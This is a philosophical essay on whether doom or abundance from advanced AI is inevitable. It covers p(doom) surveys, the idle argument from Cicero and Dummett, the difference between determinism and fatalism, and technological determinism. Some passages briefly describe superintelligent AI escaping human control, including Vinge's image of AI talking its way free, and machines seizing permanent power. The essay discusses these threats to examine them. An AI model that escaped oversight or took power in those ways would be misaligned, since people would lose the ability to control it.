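# Is the outcome of advanced AI inevitable? Determinism, human agency and the motive for AI safety work

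## The claims that doom or utopia is certain

Several companies are trying to build artificial intelligence (AI) that matches or exceeds people at most tasks that require thought, and people disagree sharply about how that will end. Most of them speak in probabilities, but some treat the outcome as certain or nearly so. One group holds that advanced AI will almost certainly end in catastrophe. Another holds that it will end in abundance and that nobody can stop it. Either belief seems to leave little reason to work for a better outcome, since effort would look wasted if disaster is coming anyway and unnecessary if abundance is.

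The fears have two sources. One is the possibility that superintelligent AI, meaning an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every cognitive task, escapes human control. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. Over years of their own time, he argued, the prisoners would surely find some "helpful advice" that happened to set them free. The other source is malicious use, in which people deliberately use AI to cause serious harm, for example in cyberattacks or in making biological weapons. Suppose a small group wants to release an engineered virus but has no trained virologist. If an AI model supplied the missing expertise, it would still be under human control, but the people controlling it would intend harm.

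An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. A virus that killed everyone would count, and so would a world in which people survive but machines permanently hold all power. A terrible war would not count if humanity recovered from it. AI safety work is research, engineering and policy meant to lower the risk of catastrophe from AI, such as testing whether operators can shut a system down or drafting a treaty on dangerous models. The term p(doom), which began partly as a joke, means a person's stated probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Someone who thinks there is a one in ten chance of this has a p(doom) of 10%.

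### Those who expect abundance

The claim that machines will inevitably bring about a transformation predates current AI systems. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces its first published statement to Vinge in 1983. Vinge called the event the Singularity, the point at which minds greater than human ones drive technical progress and human forecasts stop working. In a 1993 paper he wrote, "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will." He argued that every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so banning it only ensures that someone else gets there first. Progress would continue even if every government understood the threat and feared it. He added that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

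That "can" is a real condition, however, because Vinge allowed that the Singularity might never happen. Machine minds might prove impossible, or the hardware of his day might fall short of the brain by as much as ten orders of magnitude. He also counted human extinction among the possible results. And although he argued that nobody can prevent the Singularity, he wrote that "we are the initiators", with some freedom to set the initial conditions. He belongs with the optimists only loosely, because he was sure the Singularity would happen if it was possible but unsure whether people would like it.

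The inventor Ray Kurzweil went further in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). He argued that each stage of an evolutionary process produces more capable methods, which the next stage uses, so the pace of the process grows exponentially. He also argued that people put more resources into a technology as it becomes more cost-effective, so the rate of growth itself grows. Kurzweil expected every method to reach its limits eventually, and the shrinking of transistors to do so by 2019. But he held that a new method then takes over, as transistors replaced vacuum tubes and integrated circuits replaced single transistors. His evidence was a plot of 49 calculating machines from across the twentieth century. Computing speed per unit cost doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years from then until 1966, and every year by the time he wrote.

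From this he concluded that the twenty-first century would bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. If the pace doubles every ten years, a century adds up to (10/ln 2) × (2¹⁰ − 1), or about 14,800 years at the starting pace. The larger figure presumably comes from assuming that the doubling itself speeds up. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account of his forecasts, gives Kurzweil's two best-known dates, 2029 for an AI that can do everything a human being can and 2045 for the Singularity.

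Kurzweil is an optimist because he also believes that the new intelligence will still represent human civilization, and that to unenhanced humans it will look like a set of "transcendent servants". Without that belief, his prediction that progress "will literally get out of our control" could describe a disaster. His growth curves don't support the belief, since a plot of computing speed bears on how much thinking machines will do per dollar, not on whom they will serve. Someone could therefore accept the whole law of accelerating returns and still not know whether to expect doom or utopia.

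Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist and co-founder of Netscape, gives a more political version. In June 2023, he opened an article with the claim that AI "will not destroy the world, and in fact may save it" (SiliconANGLE, 2023). He was certain about the first half and only hopeful about the second. His "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" followed in October, and in it he wrote that the "techno-capital machine" of markets and innovation never ends and "spirals continuously upward" (Fortune, 2023). Yet Andreessen also insists on human agency, writing that people will always be "the masters of technology" (Hagy, 2023). On January 1, 2026, his firm reissued a conversation about the manifesto, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (2023).

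Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is an online movement that wants AI development to go as fast as possible, and its founders look to physics for support. Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022), both writing under pseudonyms, begin *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* with the idea that life arose from a thermodynamic process in which matter rearranges itself to extract energy from its surroundings. The movement's manifesto, quoted in Santiago Cortés's *E/acc rising*, presents technocapitalism as an engine that "cannot be stopped" and rules out any return to an earlier state. But the second law of thermodynamics holds whether or not governments license large models, so it gives little basis for predicting whether they will. Others have since argued for inevitability without appealing to physics, including the start-up Mechanize in a 2025 essay on the automation of work.

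### Those who expect doom, and the spread of estimates

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI at 99%, according to Field (2025) in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on AI risk for over two decades, give no percentage. The title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes their prediction conditional on someone building superhuman AI.

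At the other end of the scale is Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his part in the methods behind current AI. Field reports that he considers the probability effectively zero, so two experts differ by almost the whole scale. Most researchers fall somewhere between. In the largest survey, which AI Impacts runs among thousands of authors at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, roughly 40% of respondents gave catastrophic outcomes a chance of more than 10%. The majority, at 10% or below, are far from certain of doom, though a 10% risk is still far more than most people would accept from a new aircraft. Field cautions that views shift quickly and that results even a few years old may no longer hold.

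To find out where the gap comes from, Field sent a questionnaire to 1,090 people with machine-learning experience and got 111 responses. 77% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate such risks. The two views are compatible, and some respondents must have agreed with both. Opinions fell into two clusters. People in one see AI as a controllable tool and tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own and that operators can always switch off a misbehaving system. People in the other see AI as an uncontrollable agent and expect drives toward self-preservation to emerge. When asked whether people overstate catastrophic risks, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers averaged 1.57 and industry respondents 3.57.

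I would not lean hard on the numbers.

Safety researchers made up only about 9% of the sample, or roughly ten people, and most of them came through a single fellowship. Still, the clusters fit the view of Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 to warn about AI. Fisher and Severini report that he thinks optimists and pessimists differ more in disposition and mood than on technical points, and that his own worry is partly due to his being "mildly depressed". A p(doom) figure alone also doesn't show the assumptions behind it. A figure of 99% could mean "whatever anyone does" or "if companies carry on as they are", and these call for very different responses.

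### Certain that it comes, or certain how it ends

The political scientists Fisher and Severini set aside whether AI will do good or harm and examine the underlying belief that it will transform society. They call people who hold this belief transformationalists. A strong transformationalist thinks the transformation must come, and a weak one thinks it probably will. Vinge and Kurzweil are strong transformationalists, as are Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who in 2021 called the coming future "unstoppable", and Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, in his 2023 book *The Coming Wave*. The philosopher Nick Bostrom is a weak transformationalist because his prediction depends on current trends in technology continuing and on superintelligence being feasible, which he considers likely but not guaranteed.

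The distinction is independent of whether a writer is hopeful or fearful. Suleyman writes at length about risk and Altman, in that essay, writes about abundance, but both are sure that the change is coming.

According to Fisher and Severini, even the weak position requires arguing that intelligence without biology is possible and recognizable, that the long-run pattern of history will hold, and that technology will keep growing exponentially. The strong position requires certainty about all three. Someone who is 90% sure of each claim, and treats them as independent, should be only 73% sure that all three are true. The requirement of exponential growth seems too strict, though, since steady progress could also lead to superintelligent AI, only later.

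The dispute over Kurzweil's growth forecasts shows that fitting a curve to past data guarantees little about the future. The forecaster Theodore Modis objects that Kurzweil has mistaken the middle of an S-curve, which rises steeply and then levels off, for an exponential. Kurzweil replies that they disagree only about when growth will level off. Modis's own record also gives little reason for certainty. In 2005 he fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at around 72%, but in the United States it now stands near 92%. Fisher and Severini suggest comparing how fast bottlenecks and innovations multiply. Progress stagnates if bottlenecks multiply faster, stays steady if the two keep pace, and leads to something like Kurzweil's Singularity if innovations multiply faster. They cite economists who found that research productivity halves about every 13 years. But that finding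 concerns output per unit of research effort, and AI systems that do research could add a great deal of effort, so it doesn't settle which of the three outcomes to expect.

Fisher and Severini also suspect that the weak position draws on the strong one. Bostrom based his expectations on surveys of experts, and about 68% of the respondents came from conferences that the surveys' creators ran. People who attend such conferences probably already think superintelligence is likely. This is a fair reason to distrust the surveys, but it doesn't show that the answers were wrong.

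### Certainty and the call to act

People who sound certain about how AI will turn out are rarely passive. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compared three texts: MIRI's *The Problem*, Andreessen's manifesto, and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), a group concerned with AI's current harms, especially to marginalized communities. They examined whether each text depicts AI's development as inevitable or leaves room for people to shape it, and found determinism in all three.

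MIRI's staff expect superintelligent AI to disempower or kill humanity, and they call for an internationally coordinated "off switch" for its development. Andreessen expects growth and abundance if regulators don't interfere. DAIR's researchers reject the idea that AI has a fixed outcome, and say that declining to build a system is a legitimate choice. Oldenburg and Papyshev still count DAIR's researchers as determinists, because they expect AI to entrench existing inequality unless communities organize against it.

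All three texts include an "unless" of this kind, which makes it hard to call them fatalistic. If the off switch would work, the catastrophe is avoidable, and MIRI's staff believe that it is. Oldenburg and Papyshev are more convincing when they argue that each group recognizes only its own remedy and so narrows what governments consider. However, they compare only one text per group, which is weak support for claims about whole movements. Governments also write about AI in this way. An earlier study by Bareis and Katzenbach, which Oldenburg and Papyshev cite, found that policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany all present AI as inevitable and disruptive, then use its uncertain future as a reason for state leadership.

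The arguments above mix three questions that need separate answers. The first is whether the outcome is in fact inevitable, which depends on how technology develops, how rivals behave and what the groups involved can do. The answer may also differ between superintelligent AI and malicious use, since nearly all the claims of certainty above concern superintelligent AI.

Vinge thought that the Singularity was unstoppable but that people could still make it less hostile. On his view, safety work could therefore have a purpose even though the event itself was inevitable.

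Only evidence about how people actually behave can show whether believing in inevitability makes them stop working, because people may draw conclusions that don't follow from their beliefs, or fail to draw ones that do. MIRI's staff think disaster is almost certain on the present course and campaign against it anyway. But they chose this work, so their persistence is weak evidence about how the belief would affect a student deciding whether to enter the field, or a voter deciding whether to care.

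## What "inevitable" means, and how it differs from "determined"

### Inevitable for whom, and from when

An outcome is inevitable for a person or group at a given time if it has a probability of 1 whichever course they take, out of those open to them from then on. The outcome is open if its probability differs between at least two of those courses. A disaster is therefore open if some available course would lower its chance from 60% to 59%. People who call an AI outcome inevitable usually don't say who is acting, from what date, or what they are able to do.

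Some outcomes are neither inevitable nor open to your influence. If a stranger in another city is about to toss a fair coin, the chance of heads is one half whatever you do. A p(doom) figure can't show whether people can influence the outcome, since it already includes a guess about what everyone will do.

If astronomers find an asteroid that will hit the Earth in a month, and nobody has a rocket that could deflect it, the impact is inevitable for everyone. Twenty years earlier, a small push might have been enough to prevent it, so the impact may not always have been inevitable. Even when people can no longer prevent the impact, they can still reduce the number of deaths by leaving the area. Vinge made this distinction when he argued that nobody can stop the Singularity but people can influence how it starts.

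Now suppose that a space agency could deflect the asteroid but a single citizen could not. If the agency has decided not to launch, the impact is still open for the agency, but it is inevitable for a citizen who has no influence on the agency. A citizen who can vote or call a newspaper may raise the chance of a launch slightly, and then the impact is open for that citizen too.

The same thing can happen with AI. Imagine that ten governments control all the chips needed to build superintelligent AI, and that they could prevent a catastrophe by agreeing on limits. If they are not going to agree, and nothing a researcher at one company does would affect them, the catastrophe is inevitable for her, whether she resigns or stays. It is not inevitable for the ten governments together, because they could still agree. It may be inevitable for each government separately, if an agreement would only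 work with all ten and the other nine refuse. So the fact that one person can't prevent a catastrophe doesn't show that nobody can.

Governments may never agree to cooperate, but that is a prediction about what they will choose, not a limit on what they can do. A researcher has to take their refusal into account, as she would an asteroid's orbit, even though the governments themselves are free to decide otherwise. A minister who says that catastrophe is inevitable because governments won't cooperate is predicting his own conduct as if it were outside his control.

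However, a group can do something only if its members have some way of doing it together. If ten governments all want an agreement but cannot check whether the others are keeping it, the agreement may not be an option for them. Deciding what belongs in A therefore requires evidence about verification, trust and enforcement, which the definition doesn't provide.

### The idle argument

The idea that effort is pointless if the future is fixed is over two thousand years old. Greek philosophers called its standard form the idle argument, because anyone who accepted it would never do anything. Cicero, in *de Fato*, a work on fate from 44 BC, gives the example of a sick person deciding whether to call a doctor:

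1. If it is your fate to recover, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor.
2. If it is your fate not to recover, you will not recover whether or not you call a doctor.
3. It is your fate either to recover or not to recover.
4. So there is no point in calling a doctor.

Cicero points out that the argument works just as well without the word "fate", using only the premise that the statement "you will recover" has been either true or false from all eternity. The argument is therefore also a problem for people who don't believe in fate but do think there is a fact about what will happen. The AI version of the argument is that if AI is going to end well, it will do so whether or not anyone works on safety, and the same holds if it is going to end badly.

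Chrysippus, who led the Stoic school in the third century BC, believed in fate but rejected the argument. According to Cicero, he distinguished simple facts from compound ones. If it is simply fated that Socrates will die on a certain day, he will die that day whatever he does. But Laius cannot be fated to have a son, Oedipus, whether or not he sleeps with his wife, because he cannot father a son without doing so. Likewise, Milo cannot be fated to wrestle at Olympia whether or not he has an opponent. Chrysippus called such facts "co-fated". If recovery depends on seeing a doctor, you may be fated both to call one and to recover, and the call helps bring about the recovery.

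Chrysippus denied the "whether or not" in the premise about recovery. He accepted that some outcomes occur whatever a person does, and his simple facts correspond to the asteroid that nobody can deflect. He disagreed with the idle argument over how many outcomes are like that.

Not everyone thinks Chrysippus refuted the idle argument. *Alexander of Aphrodisias' Lazy Arguments against Stoic Determinism* (2022) concedes that most of what Alexander, a later follower of Aristotle, wrote against the Stoics is unconvincing, but argues that one of his versions of the idle argument succeeds. An obvious objection to Chrysippus is that he leaves the call to the doctor fated as well. That raises a worry about whether the patient is free, but it gives no reason to think that doctors don't help.

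In *Bringing About the Past*, the philosopher Michael Dummett (1964) examines a more recent version of the argument, which he recalls was popular in London during the bombing. When the siren sounds and you set off for the shelter, a fatalist tells you that you will either be killed by a bomb or you won't. If you will, he argues, your precautions will fail, and if you won't, they are unnecessary, so taking any is pointless. Some Londoners applied this to individual bombs, which either had your number on them or didn't.

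One reply to the fatalist is to deny that statements about the future are true or false yet. Epicurus gave this reply, and Cicero says at one point that he would rather follow Epicurus than grant that fate governs everything. Dummett thinks it doesn't help, because the fatalist can begin instead with "either the statement that you will be killed is going to become true, or it is going to become false" and leave the rest of the argument unchanged.

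Dummett finds the mistake in the step to "superfluous", which depends on what "if" means. Logicians often use a weak "if", on which "if q, then p" is false only when q is true and p is false. Suppose you go to the shelter and survive. On the weak reading, "if you do not take precautions, you will not be killed" is true because you take precautions. For the same reason, "if you do not take precautions, you will be killed" is also true. Since both can be true, the first cannot show that the shelter made no difference.

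In everyday speech, "whether or not" usually has a stronger meaning that concerns what would have happened otherwise. If you would have survived in your own bed, the shelter was superfluous. But the fact that you are going to survive doesn't imply that you would have survived in bed, because the shelter may be what saves you. So the premises about what happens "whether or not" you act are false on the everyday reading whenever acting matters, and although they are true on the weak reading, the conclusion doesn't follow. Dummett prefers to make his objection with the weak "if" because philosophers have found it hard to say exactly what the strong one means.

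He does accept the other half of the argument, that if you are going to be killed, any precautions you take will be ineffective. This does not make precautions pointless, because it applies only to those you actually take. A man who is killed at home while the shelter down the road stands undamaged took none, and the shelter might have saved him. Similarly, even if someone could know that AI will end in catastrophe, it would not follow that safety work was useless. The catastrophe might happen because too few people did the work.

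### Determined, but not whatever you do

Causal determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature fix every later event, including human choices. In *Experimental Philosophy on Free Will*, Nahmias and Murray (2011) define it more technically as the thesis that a complete description of the universe at one time, together with the laws of nature, logically entails a complete description at any later time. Determinism differs from fatalism, the thesis that what will happen will happen whatever we choose. Under determinism, earlier causes fix our choices, but later events still depend on those choices.

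A chess program's move can be determined without being inevitable. Given the same position, settings and hardware, a program with no random element will find the same move every time. But the move still depends on the program's search. If the search had found a forced mate starting with a different move, the program would have played that move instead. The program's determinism is therefore no reason to think it would have made the same move with the search code deleted.

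People avoid things even in a deterministic world. Machan's *Is Agent Causality Spooky?* sets out an argument that starts from the point that "inevitable" means unavoidable. Animals have long been evolving better ways to avoid harm, and a deer that sees a wolf and runs has avoided the wolf even if the laws of physics fixed in advance that the deer would run.

Determinism can also be confused with the claim that the present is necessary. Nadelhoffer, Murray and Dykhuis, in *Intuitions about Free Will and the Failure to Comprehend Determinism*, write determinism as □[(P₀ & L) → P], where P₀ describes the world at some past time, L the laws of nature, P the present, and □ means "necessarily". The formula means that any world with that past and those laws must have this present. It doesn't mean that the past or the laws had to be as they are, so it doesn't make the present necessary. The mistaken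 version is (□P₀ & □L) → □P, in which the past and the laws are themselves necessary, and so the present is too.

Many people seem to confuse determinism with a stronger idea, which Nahmias and Murray call "bypassing". It means that a person's thoughts, wishes and efforts make no difference to how she acts. They are bypassed when a stronger person moves her arm, but not when she raises it herself, even if earlier causes made her want to raise it.

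In *The Lesson of Bypassing*, Rose and Nichols describe a later study in which Murray and Nahmias gave people one of two stories. One group read about a universe in which earlier events completely cause everything, including a man's decision to have French fries. The other read about a universe that repeatedly restarts from the same conditions and always runs the same way. Participants then rated statements such as "a person's decisions have no effect on what they end up doing". The more they agreed with these statements, the less they thought anyone in such a universe could be free or responsible (a correlation of −0.73). These answers also accounted statistically for the difference between the two groups. Murray and Nahmias concluded that many people who think determinism rules out free will are reacting to bypassing, which determinism doesn't imply.

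Rose and Nichols object that the statistics don't show which judgment comes first. Murray and Nahmias tested the reverse order on their own data and found that it worked as well. Rose and Nichols then ran a new study with 60 participants, a small sample for choosing between causal models, and used software to search for the model that fitted best. The best fit was the reverse order, in which people first judge that nobody in a deterministic universe is free and then infer that decisions there do nothing. In either order, people end up agreeing that decisions have no effect, which doesn't follow from determinism.

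People don't make this inference about everything. Rose and Nichols report that people given the same kind of story still think a computer's programs and data affect what it does, and that a volcanic eruption depends on the physical processes before it. The post *Do People Think That Free Will Is Incompatible with Determinism?*, on the Experimental Philosophy Blog, treats this difference as a discovery about how people see human beings, and argues against rewording the questions to get answers that philosophers find more respectable.

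Nadelhoffer and colleagues tried to measure how common such misreadings are. They asked each participant about one of three mistakes: bypassing, fatalism, or the belief that people in a deterministic universe could have chosen differently with the past and the laws exactly the same, which would require some indeterminism. Across two studies, 81% of the 585 participants made the mistake they were asked about. In the study that used the French fries story, 98% of those asked about bypassing agreed with at least one of four bypassing statements, and 95% of those asked about fatalism agreed with at least one of four fatalism statements.

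Failing people for one slip out of four is strict, and some of the statements are arguable. Someone might agree that it was "not up to John" whether to eat fries because she thinks determinism removes freedom, without thinking that John's wants had no effect. But when the researchers averaged each person's answers instead, the overall failure rate was still 70%. By contrast, *An error theory for compatibilist intuitions* (2015) reports five studies in which people overall distinguished determinism from fatalism. How many people seem confused evidently depends on how researchers ask. None of these questions concerned AI, and finding out whether such beliefs make people try less hard takes separate experiments on motivation.

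### The incompatibilist's answer

Incompatibilists hold that nobody can have free will or moral responsibility if determinism is true. Most of them agree that determinism doesn't imply bypassing, but they object that determinism takes away an ability that freedom requires. Nahmias and Murray describe two candidates for this ability. One is choosing among alternatives while the actual past and the laws of nature stay the same. The other is being the ultimate source of one's actions, and so responsible for at least some of the conditions that led to them.

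Cicero reports an early version from Carneades, a later head of Plato's Academy. Carneades argued that if earlier causes produce everything, then all events form a single chain and happen by necessity, and nothing is in our power. But some things are in our power, he said, so not everything happens by fate.

Chrysippus had tried to show that a decision can have causes without being necessary by comparing a person to a cylinder. Someone who pushes a cylinder starts it moving, but it rolls because of its own shape. Likewise, an outside event can prompt a decision, but how the person responds depends on her character. An incompatibilist can answer that the cylinder didn't choose its shape. Cicero thought Chrysippus was trying to hold a middle position but ended up affirming necessity in spite of himself.

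This dispute affects the definition of inevitability because the definition refers to what an agent *can* do. Suppose determinism is true and people can do only what the past and the laws of nature lead them to do. Then A always contains exactly one course of action, and everything that happens is inevitable for everyone. An asteroid that an agency could deflect but doesn't would be just as inevitable as one beyond any rocket's reach. Mission planners still need a word for that difference, and so do people deciding whether to fund AI safety work.

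The definition therefore uses "can" in its everyday sense. A government can sign a treaty if it has the authority and the opportunity, and would sign if it decided to. Incompatibilists may reasonably say that this isn't enough for moral responsibility, but they have no reason to deny that the treaty's effects depend on whether the government signs it. The case for acting needs only that dependence. In the 3:16 AM interview *questioning willusionism*, Nahmias suggests that the traditional threat from determinism is not the one that ordinary people worry about. Someone who feels helpless about AI is more likely to be asking whether anything she does will matter than whether she could have chosen differently given the same past and laws of nature.

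### Deliberating about what is settled

A better argument for resignation starts from prediction. If you knew for certain which choice you were going to make and what would come of it, it is hard to see what would be left to decide. Dummett makes a related argument that someone who thinks she can predict that an event won't happen cannot consistently believe that she can do anything to bring it about. For example, someone who is certain that no treaty on AI will ever exist cannot consistently believe that she could produce one.

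Dummett illustrates the role of knowledge with an invented tribe whose young men leave for six days to hunt lions. The chief dances for all six days to make them brave, although the hunt ends after the fourth. When visitors object that the young men have already been either brave or cowardly, the chief replies that he doesn't yet know which. He stops once the party returns and observers report what happened, so his dancing depends less on whether the outcome is settled than on whether he knows it. Dummett doesn't think the dances work, but he finds the chief's reasoning surprisingly hard to refute.

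Deliberation about the future is less strange than this, because the choice can affect the outcome. A patient may believe that the past and the laws of nature already fix whether she will call a doctor. She can't learn from that belief whether she will call, so she still has to work out whether calling would help. If she becomes sure that she won't call, she has nothing left to decide, but usually she is sure because she has already decided. Dummett distinguishes this kind of knowledge, which comes from a person's own intention, from predictions based on causal laws. A decision isn't pointless just because you know what you will do once you have made it.

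Even if deterministic laws fix what a person will do, it doesn't follow that a powerful enough predictor could tell her in advance what she will do and be right. In *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, Dorst considers an intelligence that knows the initial conditions and all the laws, and so could apparently predict everything. He then imagines a device built to falsify any prediction about itself that it receives. A simple example would be a lamp that switches off when it receives the prediction "on" and switches on when it receives "off". The whole system can follow deterministic laws perfectly, and still no prediction given to the lamp about its state will come true. Dorst thinks that philosophers have underestimated this paradox and that existing solutions fail.

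Many forecasts about people come true. But a government that learns of a forecast about its own AI policy can change the policy in response, and it has no good reason to treat the forecast as a report of something that has already happened.

### "If anyone builds it"

The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, expresses conditional inevitability, the claim that an outcome is certain if somebody takes an avoidable step. "If you drink this poison, you will die" has the same form. Someone who believes this has an excellent reason not to drink, so it would be odd to call her a fatalist.

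The book's introduction states a narrower condition than its title: that a superintelligence is built with anything like current techniques, on anything like the current understanding of AI. Yudkowsky and Soares think people could avoid the disaster by not building such a system, and perhaps one day by learning enough to build it differently. They ask governments for an international halt to the race and ask readers to press for one. This request fits the condition, since a halt would prevent the step they think leads to everyone's death.

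If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, whether human extinction is inevitable also depends on timing. Before anyone builds such a system, governments could still prevent extinction, so it is not inevitable for them. Afterward, it is inevitable for everyone, because nothing people could do would save them. Their claim applies whoever builds the system, so a company that stays out of the race does not avoid the disaster if another goes ahead, and everyone who could build the system would have to refrain to prevent it.

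Vinge's claim that if the Singularity can happen, it will, looks similar to Yudkowsky and Soares's claim but depends on a very different condition. Vinge's condition is that machine superintelligence is possible, which nobody can change by deciding not to build it. Yudkowsky and Soares's condition is that somebody builds it, which a government could try to prevent.

How certain someone is of the conditional also affects which work they think is worthwhile. A reader who fully accepts it should expect little from adding safety measures to a superintelligence otherwise built with today's methods, and much more from keeping anyone from building one. A reader who thinks such a system would have a 40% chance of killing everyone has reason to support both. Neither view implies that the disaster will happen, because both are about what would follow if someone built the system.

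Concluding "everyone will die" from "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" requires the premise that somebody will build it. Concluding that everyone's death is inevitable requires the stronger premise that somebody will build it whatever governments, companies and voters do. Without that stronger premise, the inference makes the same mistake as the confused version of determinism, which treats an event as necessary because its connection to an earlier event is necessary. Yudkowsky and Soares don't make this inference, and their call for a halt would be pointless if they did.

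## Does technology follow a fixed course?

Technological determinism is the thesis that technology develops along a course of its own and shapes society more than society shapes it. If true, it could support the claim that somebody will build superintelligent AI whatever governments, companies and voters do. The thesis doesn't depend on causal determinism, so a physicist who thinks some events happen by pure chance could still believe that steam power was inevitable.

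The thesis combines the claim that technology develops along a fixed course with the claim that its effects on society are fixed. People can accept either claim without the other. One historian might think that nobody was bound to invent the printing press, but that once printers had it, religious upheaval would follow whatever rulers did. Another might think that the press was bound to come, but that its effects depended on who owned the presses. Saying that superintelligent AI is inevitable requires only the first claim, but saying that it will inevitably end in doom or abundance requires both.

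### How competition could fix the course

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, distinguishes a strong and a weak form of technological determinism. In the strong form, technology follows an internal logic and dictates how society changes. In the weak form, society also influences technology, but technical momentum matters more. The strong form needs an explanation of how this internal logic works, since research needs people to fund it and carry it out, and they could apparently choose to do something else.

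In 2015, the political scientist Allan Dafoe offered an explanation he called military–economic adaptationism. He argued that military and economic competition limits which choices a society can make and still survive. Suppose two neighboring kings can both buy guns, and one refuses because he thinks guns are dishonorable. If the other king buys them and invades, the first kingdom must either arm itself quickly or disappear. A visitor a century later will find guns everywhere, even though the first king was free to refuse them. Economic competition can have the same effect, because a country that produces more can afford a larger army.

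Dafoe also argued that determinists and their opponents, who emphasize how people shape technology, can both be right under different conditions. The most important condition is the scale of analysis. A manager's tastes may decide what one laboratory builds over five years, but such differences matter less across a whole continent over several centuries, where the effects of competition are easier to see.

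The mechanism works only if rivals can threaten each other, the technology gives its adopters a large advantage, and the rivals can't agree to do without it. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas lists a 250-year ban on firearms in Japan among cases of delay and restraint. Historians dispute how complete the ban was. Japan was mostly at peace in that period and had little to fear from foreign armies, but it rearmed after Western warships arrived in the 1850s.

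Superintelligent AI may not meet the condition about advantage. A king who buys guns usually survives to benefit from them. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, no country will gain an advantage by building superintelligent AI first, because it will kill everyone. Competition could still push leaders to build it, but only if they expected to benefit. Persuading them otherwise could therefore weaken the pressure, which would have been much harder with guns.

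### The technological completion conjecture

Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, makes a claim about the very long run that doesn't depend on rivalry. According to his technological completion conjecture, if scientific and technological efforts "do not effectively cease", people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. A basic capability is something like crossing an ocean in a few hours, rather than a particular aircraft design. A technology is possible if it is consistent with physical laws and material constraints.

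Bostrom argues that neglected technologies become easier to develop over time. Even if nobody funds one, scientists elsewhere keep improving their instruments and theories. Eventually it takes very little effort to develop, or somebody reaches the same capability another way. On this view, funding decisions can affect when people obtain a capability, but not whether they do.

He names two ways in which the conjecture could be false. Some capability might be so difficult that people would never reach it however long they tried. Or people might be able to develop a technology and still never do so, while the rest of science carried on. A permanent worldwide ban on superintelligent AI would be an example, if it held. The conjecture applies only if scientific research continues, so a war that ended research for good would leave many capabilities out of reach without making the conjecture false.

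Even if the conjecture is true, it doesn't mean that nobody can affect the course of AI. It doesn't specify dates, so it is compatible with a delay of 500 years. Bostrom says that the results may depend on the order in which technologies arrive, on laws and cultures, on people's choices and on chance. He adds that having a capability doesn't mean that anyone will use it. Someone could accept both the conjecture and these points and still work to delay superintelligent AI by 50 years.

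### The Mechanize argument

Mechanize is a start-up that wants to automate the whole economy. Its founders, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, compare humanity to a stream flowing down into a valley. People can put barriers in its way, but these only delay its arrival at the valley floor. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Inventions arrive soon after they become possible, and often several people make them independently.
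2. Societies that have had no contact with each other develop the same basic technologies.
3. Efforts to prevent a technology fail if it gives adopters a quick and overwhelming economic or military advantage.
4. AI that can do whole jobs without human help gives such an advantage.
5. So people will build AI that automates virtually all jobs, whatever anyone chooses now.

Barnett and colleagues' conclusion is about work and leaves open whether AI will cause a catastrophe. An economy in which machines do every job could be good or terrible for people, so they need a separate argument that full automation is desirable. They expect it to bring medical cures, longer lives and enormous wealth. But AI that could replace every scientist and engineer would be superintelligent or close to it, so their argument about work also matters to whether the outcome of advanced AI is inevitable.

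The entrepreneur Luke Drago answers the essay point by point in *Technocalvinism*. The title refers to John Calvin's doctrine that God decides before people are born whom to save and whom to damn. Drago thinks the founders of Mechanize have a similar faith in technology, and that this faith lets people who speed up harmful inventions feel blameless.

### Simultaneous invention

In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way to make aluminum, by passing an electric current through aluminum oxide dissolved in molten cryolite. In 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany each ran a jet engine in the spring of 1937. Barnett and colleagues use these examples and quote the sociologist Robert Merton,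 who thought that multiple discovery is normal in science and that discoveries made only once are what need explaining.

The examples are good evidence that single inventors are replaceable. If Hall had never worked on aluminum, manufacturers could still have used Héroult's method. But the examples are much weaker evidence that the method would have appeared under any policy, because both men could read the same chemistry, use electric generators and hope to sell cheap aluminum. Those conditions would have remained if one of them had quit, but a law or a treaty could have changed them.

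Suppose ten teams are working on an invention, and each independently has a 30% chance of succeeding within a decade. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. If one team gives up, the chance is still about 96%. But if governments agree on limits that reduce each team's chance to 3%, the chance that at least one succeeds falls to 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26%. One researcher's resignation would therefore make almost no difference, but it doesn't follow that nothing else could.

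Lists of simultaneous inventions are also a biased sample, because nobody can easily list the things that people could have invented and didn't. Some known delays were very long. According to the Verfassungsblog essay, people had been weaving for 5,000 years before the flying shuttle appeared in 1733, and the English went without mechanized sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Drago adds the example of a Greek mechanical computer from the second century BC that was used to track the heavens. Nobody matched its complexity until at least the fourteenth century AD. All these delays ended, so they are stronger evidence against the claim that inventions arrive soon than against the claim that they arrive eventually.

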